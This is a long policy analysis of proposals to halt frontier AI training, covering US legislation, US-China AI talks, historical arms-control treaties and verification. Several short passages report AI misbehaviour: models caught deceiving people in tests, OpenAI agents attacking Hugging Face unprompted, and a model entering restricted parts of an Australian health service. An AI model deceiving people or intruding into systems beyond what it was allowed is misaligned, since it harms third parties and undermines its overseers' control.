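Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Prosecutors might have argued that companies were already selling such systems. The definition in the final bill's press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI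 that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

The new wording is still hard to apply, because whether a model counts as superintelligent depends on which kinds of mental work regulators test. If it beats people at 51 out of 100 kinds, it is superintelligent, and its developer may have committed a crime. If regulators add ten more kinds, and the model is worse than people at all ten, it beats people at only 51 out of 110, or 46%, and is legal. The result also depends on whether regulators compare the model with an average adult or a leading specialist. The department could settle these questions by publishing a list of tests and a standard of comparison, but a company could then train a model to score just below the limit.

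A bigger problem is that nobody can test a model before it exists, so a company might discover that it had built a superintelligence only after breaking the law. Nobody can safely test whether a model could destroy humanity either, so regulators would have to infer this from lesser abilities. The bill lists some of these as "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the model's own functions. But researchers have caught existing models deceiving people in tests, so a strict reading of the bill could outlaw products that millions of people use.

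The compute threshold would be much easier to enforce, because a company knows roughly how large a training run will be before it begins. Congress could require permission for runs above that threshold and let the department judge capabilities case by case. Regulators would then use the definition of superintelligence as a guide to what to prevent, and it would not have to be precise enough for a criminal trial.

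Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a milder bill that also uses a compute threshold. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require government testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Sanders and Casar's limit. Congress would have to approve any new definition, whereas Sanders and Casar would let the head of the department change the threshold every year. Their approach would make it easier for the department to keep up with the technology, but a president hostile to the law could also have the threshold raised until it covered nothing.

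### After the midterms

In January 2027 Democrats will control the House by at least 259 to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. Sanders and Casar's bill was still in committee in November and will lapse when the current Congress ends. Sanders plans to revive it in the next, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

The Democratic Party has promised to act on AI but not promised a halt. Ansari wants a pause at the top of its agenda on the first day. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports plans for new laws on AI systems and data centers. But the spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats have since reelected as their leader, promised to address AI's risks "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as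 Democrats hope to move quickly*). Senator John Hickenlooper, who wants a plan ready on the first day, listed outside evaluation, national security and clear rules as his priorities.

Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as already split in June between compromising with Republicans and seeking sweeping rules. Some on the left reject the premise of a halt. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that the companies may want a slowdown because they are spending money so quickly, and asks why lawmakers don't use existing laws.

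Committees are another obstacle. Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to bring together the Senate's work on AI, but it is unclear whether the heads of existing committees will support it. In the House, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions. Sanders will probably chair the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, but his bill went to the Commerce Committee. Even a sympathetic chair there would have to choose between it and several milder bills with Republican support. Sanders' earlier bill for a moratorium on new data centers went to the same committee in March, and Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for it.

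### The president and the China argument

President Trump can veto any bill that the Democrats pass. In September he said of AI at the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He presents AI as a race against China that the United States is winning and that will decide which country ends up ahead.

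If every Democrat voted for a halt, the bill would need 4 Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Democrats are far from united on a halt, so more Republican votes would be needed in practice. Unless Trump changes his mind or leaves office early, a president willing to sign a halt could take office in January 2029 at the earliest. Several possible Democratic candidates are already publishing plans for AI, including Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California.

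The China argument gives members of both parties a reason to oppose a halt that binds only Americans. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union. That is a good argument for talks with China but a weaker one for a bill that pauses American work first, because Reagan kept building missiles while he negotiated. Sanders and Casar can reply that a country that has paused has more credibility when it asks another to pause. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, asks only for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

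Trump's record on AI is less consistent than his speeches. He rejects a general slowdown but may be willing to stop a particular model that looks like a security threat. Export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the controls as part of an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight. Lawmakers from both parties questioned the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider.

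A future president might try to halt training without Congress, but courts could rule against it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no law gave him that power.

### Money

The technology industry can make it politically risky to support a halt. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It followed the example of Fairshake, a fund that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and its advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency. A fund like this can attack a candidate over prices or immigration without having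 to persuade voters that AI is safe. Other politicians will understand that the candidate's position on AI prompted the attack.

Some of the industry's money goes toward supporting regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. But Anthropic opposes a halt, so a politician who supports one can't count on its help. The Democrats' victory in November doesn't show how well the spending worked, because the funds support candidates in both parties.

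The economy's dependence on AI investment may do more than campaign money to deter politicians from supporting a halt. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, though he thought other sectors would have grown more without the AI boom. When Nvidia's chief executive resigned during a scandal in November 2026, the company lost about $1 trillion in market value within days. Investors would probably react much more strongly to a halt, and many voters hold technology shares in their retirement savings. Customers would still use data centers to run existing models, but companies have raised money by promising much better ones.

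Sanders thinks Trump is "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown," according to the Los Angeles Times. If that is right, a crash in AI shares might weaken Trump's objection, because a halt would then put less growth at risk. But a crash might also make politicians desperate to revive the industry.

### Federal or state law

States can regulate AI while Congress is deadlocked, and California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier models. AI companies dislike following different rules in each state and want federal law to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

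The dispute now centers on whether federal rules should be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports. On November 19 Trahan proposed making it a floor, but Obernolte, her Republican partner, has not agreed. Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, would reject a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

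A federal ceiling on state AI laws would make a halt harder, because a weak federal law could prevent California from passing a strong one. California is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has more power over frontier AI than any other state. After the midterms Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. But a company could respond to a halt in one state by training its models in another. Because the companies want a ceiling, Congress could offer it in a trade, and supporters of a halt have to decide what they would accept in return.

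### Unusual allies

AI has brought together politicians who agree on little else. In September Sanders attended a conference on AI with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. That month, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A new House caucus on AI safety has two Democratic chairs, one Republican chair and more than two dozen members.

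These allies distrust technology companies and fear losing control of AI, but they disagree about the remedy. A conservative who distrusts the federal government may not want to give it a new department with power over a whole industry. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". An alliance like this can more easily pass a narrow bill, especially one about China or national security, than a bill that carries Sanders' name.

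### China, the European Union and Britain

In China, Xi Jinping and other Communist Party leaders could order a halt without a vote. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, and most of a large industry disappeared within months. The Cyberspace Administration of China already screens generative AI services before companies offer them to the public, but its rules exempt research and development that doesn't reach the public.

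China's leaders want economic growth, political control and independence from American technology. They have relaxed AI rules for the sake of growth before. Regulators published strict draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and loosened them by July, after companies and experts objected. A national plan from August 2025 sets a target of more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. China could probably meet much of that target without training the world's most capable models, so its leaders might accept a limit on frontier training more readily than a limit on use, if they believed that the United States would obey it too. They might also act alone if an AI system threatened the party's control. Public pressure sometimes matters too. The government abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, shortly after street protests, although the policy was also damaging the economy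 and failing to contain the virus.

The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous general-purpose model in the European Union, but it has no comparable power to stop a company from training one in Texas. A European halt would need a new law, proposed by the Commission and approved by the European Parliament and at least 55% of member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect their own AI companies. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's people, so they could block a halt with one more government. Europe's main influence is its market. It could refuse to admit models trained in breach of an international halt, though the United States might retaliate.

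A British government with a secure majority in the House of Commons could legislate quickly. In March 2020, Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within six days of its introduction. A British halt would directly affect London-based Google DeepMind, but Google could move the work to the United States. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and more than 100 parliamentarians have since asked for similar rules. But British ministers would be more likely to join an American halt than to start one, because the government has been reluctant to differ from Washington. In February 2025, it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

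### What could pass in the United States

Most of the main alternatives to Sanders and Casar's bill would let companies continue frontier training.

| Proposal | Who proposed it | What it would let the government do |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Sanders and Casar | Pause advanced training and ban superintelligence |
| **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act** | Hawley and Blumenthal | Keep untested models off the market |
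| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Lieu and Moran | Shut down some widely sold systems after an incident |
| **Draft federal bill** | Anthropic | Ask a judge to block a model's release or use |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Obernolte and Trahan | Require reports and outside audits |
| **Chip Security Act** | Members of both parties | Find out where exported AI chips are |

The AI Kill Switch Act seems closest to a halt because it would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their systems. Lieu, who introduced it with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants Congress to pass it before January. But it covers a system sold to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year, so it could not stop the training of a new model. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill,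 began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Anthropic's draft sets an even stricter standard for a halt. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model might soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

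The smallest step that could pass now is a requirement to track exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and tell the government if they suspected that prohibited users had them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Governments would need similar information to check that nobody was secretly training a model during a halt. The step is small because the bill would not limit what American companies train on chips at home.

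Its chances are good for three reasons. The Nvidia scandal has angered both parties. The Republican House speaker and the House Democratic leader both support adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. Nvidia has also begun to require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is impractical. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Steinhauser put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass as high as 65%, though he is an advocate. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants its military spending. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. A greater risk is that negotiators will drop the chip measures, as they dropped a different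 limit on chip exports from the defense bill in 2025.

A law that binds American developers probably won't pass before 2027. The most likely candidate is a version of the FRONTIER Act that requires incident reports and outside audits. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says that large AI developers and safety advocates both support these measures. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Commerce Committee, hopes the two parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. Trahan's new version would also require companies to disclose to what extent their AI is building its own successors and to submit to audits of that work. Regulators would then know when recursive self-improvement was getting out of control, but they would need another law to stop it.

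## What could bring the United States and China to an agreement

An American law that halted frontier training would leave China free to continue, which is one of the main objections to such a law. An agreement between the two governments would remove that objection. By December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit what either country trains.

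### Two countries and a seven-month gap

American and Chinese companies do nearly all of the world's frontier training. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. Epoch thought it had found only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have reasons to keep quiet about their machines, so China's real share may be higher. A halt would need both countries to comply, and their compliance would be enough to cover most of the problem.

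Finke estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones, and any agreement has to address that gap. If both countries stopped frontier training on the same day, China would be agreeing to stay behind for as long as the halt lasted. If they instead agreed on a ceiling at the level of the best American model, Chinese companies could continue training until they reached it, and the United States would give up its lead.

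A smaller American lead would make this bargain easier, because the United States would have less to give up, but it would also make cheating more dangerous. With a seven-month lead, the United States could discover a secret Chinese training program after six months and still be slightly ahead, if the secret program moved no faster than an open one. With a two-month lead, the same discovery would come four months too late. China has no such margin, because any American cheating would add to an existing lead. It therefore has at least as much to gain from early detection as the United States does.

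How much each government values the lead also depends on what it expects at the end of the race. Trump told reporters in November, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI. A president who believes this will want to race even if he is certain China would stop.

### What the governments agreed in September

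AI became a subject of the talks between Trump and Xi Jinping when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought that the visit had made discussions of AI more practical and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

The first formal session on AI took place during trade talks in New York and Washington between September 20 and 23. *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, names the people in charge as Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also lead the trade negotiations. This arrangement helps because the two men meet often and have their leaders' confidence. But it ties AI to tariffs and chips, so a collapse of the trade talks could end the AI talks too.

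Xi then came to Washington for a state visit, and the two governments published nearly identical accounts of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the accounts side by side. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose. The next exchange would occur "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Both governments also promised a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither text mentioned a limit on training.

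The two governments differed over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "SI" instead of "AI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name hardly matters, but Washington had announced an agreement that Beijing didn't quite confirm, and the same thing happened in November on a more important issue.

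### What happened in November

Vice Premier He and Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke by video on November 6. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) records "serious concern" about American trade restrictions and does not mention AI. Four days later, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that Trump's coming meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue.

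Trump and Xi met on November 19 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies. They discussed AI, and Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against its safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It is unclear whether He and Bessent's dialogue held its promised second session. As of two days before the leaders met, neither government had announced a date for it, and neither seems to have published an agenda or results since.

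At the summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the next day, in Washington, he announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", which a halt to frontier training would almost certainly do.

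Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed never to start a major military operation on an AI system's decision alone. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control in general but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Part of the idea dates from 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By November 28 neither government had explained how the new understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

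Even if the promise were written down and monitored, it would restrict only how armies use AI. Both countries could keep it and still train more capable models for military use.

### From an alert to a limit on training

An incident channel is a way for one government to tell the other that something has gone wrong. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company on its own initiative, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the American military. A prompt explanation through the channel could stop Beijing from retaliating.

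EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements don't yet specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. A government could report only the incidents it knew about, and it would usually depend on companies to disclose them. The channel also connects only the United States and China, but another country may need the warning most, as Australia did when an OpenAI model got into restricted parts of a health statistics service there in June 2026.

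A working line doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer it, either. The American and Chinese defense ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defense chiefs, and China refused.

The governments would have to agree on what makes a model dangerous, how to test for it, and which training runs to declare to each other before they could get from this channel to a limit on training. They would then need a way to check the declarations and a reason to accept a limit. The Cold War is a rough guide to how long that can take. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They first limited their long-range missiles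 in 1972, nine years after the hotline.

### Why each side distrusts the other

Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", that Chinese models are dangerous and are behind the AI-based cyberattacks people see, and that better American models are the best defense. He sees no conflict between this position and human control of weapons, and he is right. But if better American models are the best defense against Chinese AI, a halt would remove that defense.

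Chinese officials and commentators have their own suspicions. State-backed media called Amodei's September warnings fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage. Amodei's plan leaves coordination with authoritarian states until last, and he also wants to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power, so a reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that he is offering China a slowdown that would keep it in second place. Trump, meanwhile, called the same fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Each government suspected that the warnings served the other, which at least suggests that the people giving them weren't working for either.

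The motives for the talks are also disputed. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argued before the September summit that Washington wanted an AI dialogue because it feared losing the race, and they predicted that it would tighten its controls on China anyway.

On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the U.S. Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China could retaliate strongly because it refines most of the world's gallium, rare earths and other minerals that chipmakers need.

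Chip controls both hurt and help the chances of an agreement. To China they look like a halt that applies only to China, which makes an American proposal for a joint halt hard to take seriously. But they also give the United States something to trade. It could offer China more chips for running existing models in return for a limit on training new ones, if inspectors could tell the two uses apart. That offer loses value as China learns to do without American chips. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they can buy under license, while they build up their own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks China is many years behind in chips. If so, the United States has some time to make the trade, though its officials may conclude that they don't need to.

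### A staged path

The two governments are nominally on a path that starts with small exchanges and builds up to limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests they first share technical information that isn't sensitive. They could then agree on which incidents to report, compare tests, announce their largest training runs in advance, and admit inspectors, all before limiting anything.

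The case for going slowly is that each kept promise is evidence about the next one. Suppose the American government thinks there is a 30% chance that China would honor a halt. It expects a sincere China to carry out any one preliminary step with a probability of 90%, and an insincere China with a probability of 50%. After China has carried out *n* steps, the probability that it is sincere is

0.3 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.7 × 0.5ⁿ).

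The estimated chance that the government is sincere rises from 30% to 44% after one step, 58% after two and 71% after three. But if a step demands so little that an insincere government would take it as often as a sincere one, the estimate stays at 30% however many times the step is repeated. Exchanging views on risks and benefits is such a step. Letting foreign experts into a data center would be much more informative.

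The staged path may be too slow. The sequence took nine years with missiles, and a similar pace would be far too slow for AI if recursive self-improvement arrives soon, as several company leaders expect. Governments could also stop halfway and present the hotline as the achievement.

### A treaty that waits for a trigger

Governments could negotiate and sign a conditional treaty now, which would take effect only when AI reaches a stated level of danger. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has proposed a version in which national AI safety institutes would assess the most advanced models, and the signatories would stop training if the risk of losing control became unacceptable. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary could sign without expecting ever to have to stop.

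The difficulty is telling when a model has reached the capability threshold that triggers the halt. Suppose capability doubles every four months on some agreed measure, and experts need four months to confirm that a model has crossed the threshold. By then the best models will be twice as capable as the treaty intended. Setting the threshold at half the dangerous level would solve this, but both countries would have to give up further progress sooner. The American lead is also a problem, because American companies would probably reach the threshold first. Either China would have to stop seven months short of it, or the United States would have to wait for China to catch up.

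Scientists from both countries have already worked on where to draw such lines. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, began in Britain in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, agreed on several red lines, or things no AI system should ever do. These included copying or improving itself without human approval, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, and deceiving its makers. Chinese and Western experts can evidently agree about the dangers, although these experts had chosen to attend and were speaking for themselves.

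In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, backed by more than 200 prominent people, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, no agreement is in sight. AI systems may already have crossed some of the lines. Researchers have caught models deceiving people, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. If governments adopted the 2024 list today, they would have to decide what to do about systems that companies already run. If they did nothing, developers would learn that they could ignore the lines. A rule against AI that builds its successors without human approval looks more promising, because companies have not yet entirely crossed that line and both presidents talk about keeping people in charge.

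### Other states and the United Nations

Other governments could start limiting frontier training without the United States and China. Some of them control supplies that it depends on. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, Japan supplies materials and equipment, and South Korea dominates advanced memory. If all four withheld these products from anyone who trained beyond an agreed limit, they could slow the whole field. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection, and it is hard to imagine them using this power against the United States.

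Most states are instead joining groups led by the United States or China. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, describes the two main ones. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains and depend less on China, has 26 signatories. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, has grown from 29 members to 37, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. Neither group exists to limit training. Still, the blocs are looser than those of the Cold War. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and Australia agreed to an AI safety dialogue with Beijing days after signing Pax Silica's latest declaration. Such states could host talks, propose compromises on inspection, or agree in advance to join whatever Washington and Beijing sign.

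The United Nations can give an agreement legitimacy, and both governments will accept mild texts there. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions, one led by the United States and one by China, and each country supported the other's. The Assembly has since set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. But it can't bind a great power. The Security Council can, but both countries have a veto there. Trump also rejects "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

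The treaty banning nuclear weapons shows the risk of going ahead without the states that matter. In 2017, 122 countries voted at the United Nations to adopt it, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined.

### Three earlier agreements

Rival governments have given up dangerous activities before. Four factors help explain when they did so and whether it worked: whether they agreed that the activity was harmful, how much they lost by giving it up, how easily they could check each other's compliance, and whether they had a substitute.

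| | Nuclear tests, 1963 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Ozone, 1987 | AI halt, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared belief in harm** | Strong, about fallout | Fairly strong | Strong, and growing | Partial |
| **Cost of abstaining** | Low | Low for the United States | Moderate, then falling | Very high |
| **Ease of checking** | Easy above ground | Very hard | Fairly easy | Disputed |
| **Substitute** | Underground tests | Nuclear weapons | Other chemicals | Existing models |

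#### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain first tried an informal halt to nuclear testing in 1958. It lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a large series of tests, and the United States resumed within two weeks. Negotiators also sought a treaty banning all tests but couldn't agree on inspections. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered three.

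In August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. They still allowed underground tests because they couldn't check whether the other side was obeying a ban on them. People in both countries had good reason to fear fallout, which was turning up in children's teeth. The treaty reduced fallout but hardly slowed the arms race, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it.

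If an agreement limited only the size of training runs, developers could keep improving AI through better data and methods, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing nuclear weapons underground after the 1963 treaty banned tests elsewhere.

China, which did not test its first nuclear bomb until October 1964, denounced the treaty as a fraud by countries that wanted to keep their monopoly. This suspicion had some basis, because Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, had told senators that the treaty would prolong their country's technological superiority over the Soviet Union. An American president might need to make the same argument to persuade the Senate to support an AI halt, and the Chinese government would hear it too.

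#### The Biological Weapons Convention

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. He gave up little, because his advisers thought the weapons had limited military value and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections.

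The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth within a year, but the Soviet government never admitted it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, as president of Russia.

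For thirteen years after the leak, a treaty partner could deny the most visible evidence of a huge violation. The United States survived being cheated because it had another deterrent, but a country that stopped training AI while its rival secretly continued might not have one. Later attempts to add inspections failed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft partly because inspections might expose drug companies' trade secrets, an objection AI companies would share.

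#### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful of the three agreements dealt with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists identified the danger in 1974. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most CFC sprays within a few years, without waiting for other countries. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

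Governments agreed to the treaty before researchers had proved what caused the ozone hole. Its terms also solved much of the problem of trust. It would take effect only when at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country had to go first alone. Members had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change, after which China and India joined. As the evidence and the substitutes improved, governments turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out.

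Scientists could also detect violations. In 2018, they noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

Several of these devices would suit AI, especially the ratification rule. A halt that took effect only when the United States and China had both ratified it would spare each of them the risk of stopping alone. A fund or a supply of chips could compensate China for accepting a limit before it had caught up. But AI lacks a substitute like the one that helped with CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support limits when it had other chemicals to sell. A halt would preserve the benefits of existing AI models, which can do a great deal of useful work, but those models are no substitute for a more capable one if a government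 wants to be ahead of its rival.

A halt to frontier training does worse on the four questions than any of the three treaties did. The largest problem is how much the two countries would have to give up. The superpowers gave up tests they could move underground and weapons their generals didn't much want, whereas Trump and Bessent say AI will decide who wins.

### The chances of an agreement in December 2026

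The two governments are very unlikely to agree on a halt before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless something changes their view of what they would give up. Xi talks about human control more readily than Trump does, but he has not proposed a limit on training either, and he risks little by talking this way while the United States is refusing a limit. Both governments could change course quickly. Trump went from rejecting guardrails to announcing some in about a day, and Xi doesn't need a parliament's permission to change policy.

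Smaller agreements are realistic within a year. The easiest would be a list of incidents that each side must report, with named officials to answer the hotline. An exchange of testing methods is also plausible, since Bessent has said he expects one. The most useful addition would be a joint promise that no company in either country will let AI systems build more capable successors without human approval. This would be consistent with both presidents' public statements and would not affect existing products. It would also be the first agreement between the two countries on how companies develop AI rather than how armies use it. Without checks on compliance, however, it would resemble the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention more than the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

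Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The trade truce that keeps their negotiators talking expires in January.

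## Whether a halt could be checked and sustained

A government that wants a halt may still refuse to sign one because it doubts it would catch a rival who cheated. In an assurance game, good inspections can substitute for trust. They also let a government that intends to comply prove that it is complying, which it could not otherwise do.

Inspections don't have to be perfect, but they have to be quick. Let *d* be the time it takes to detect a secret project, *r* the time it takes to respond, and *b* the time the cheat needs to gain a dangerous lead. A halt is reasonably safe to sign if

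*d* + *r* < *b*.

Nuclear negotiators call *b* the breakout time. *AI Breakout Time: A Mechanism for an Enforceable AI Pause* proposes basing an AI agreement on it, as diplomats did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They chose limits on uranium enrichment that would keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

Each government's decisions depend on what it believes about these times. Suppose American inspectors could find a secret Chinese project within a month. American officials may still refuse to sign if they expect the search to take a year, and Chinese officials who expect the same may be tempted to cheat.

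Inspections can also expose secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare for this reason. An inspector who sees enough of a data center to rule out cheating may also learn how to copy or attack it.

### The most detailed draft

Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty in November 2025 that aims to prevent superintelligence. Nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce something dangerous, so they set low limits on training size.

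| Size of a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

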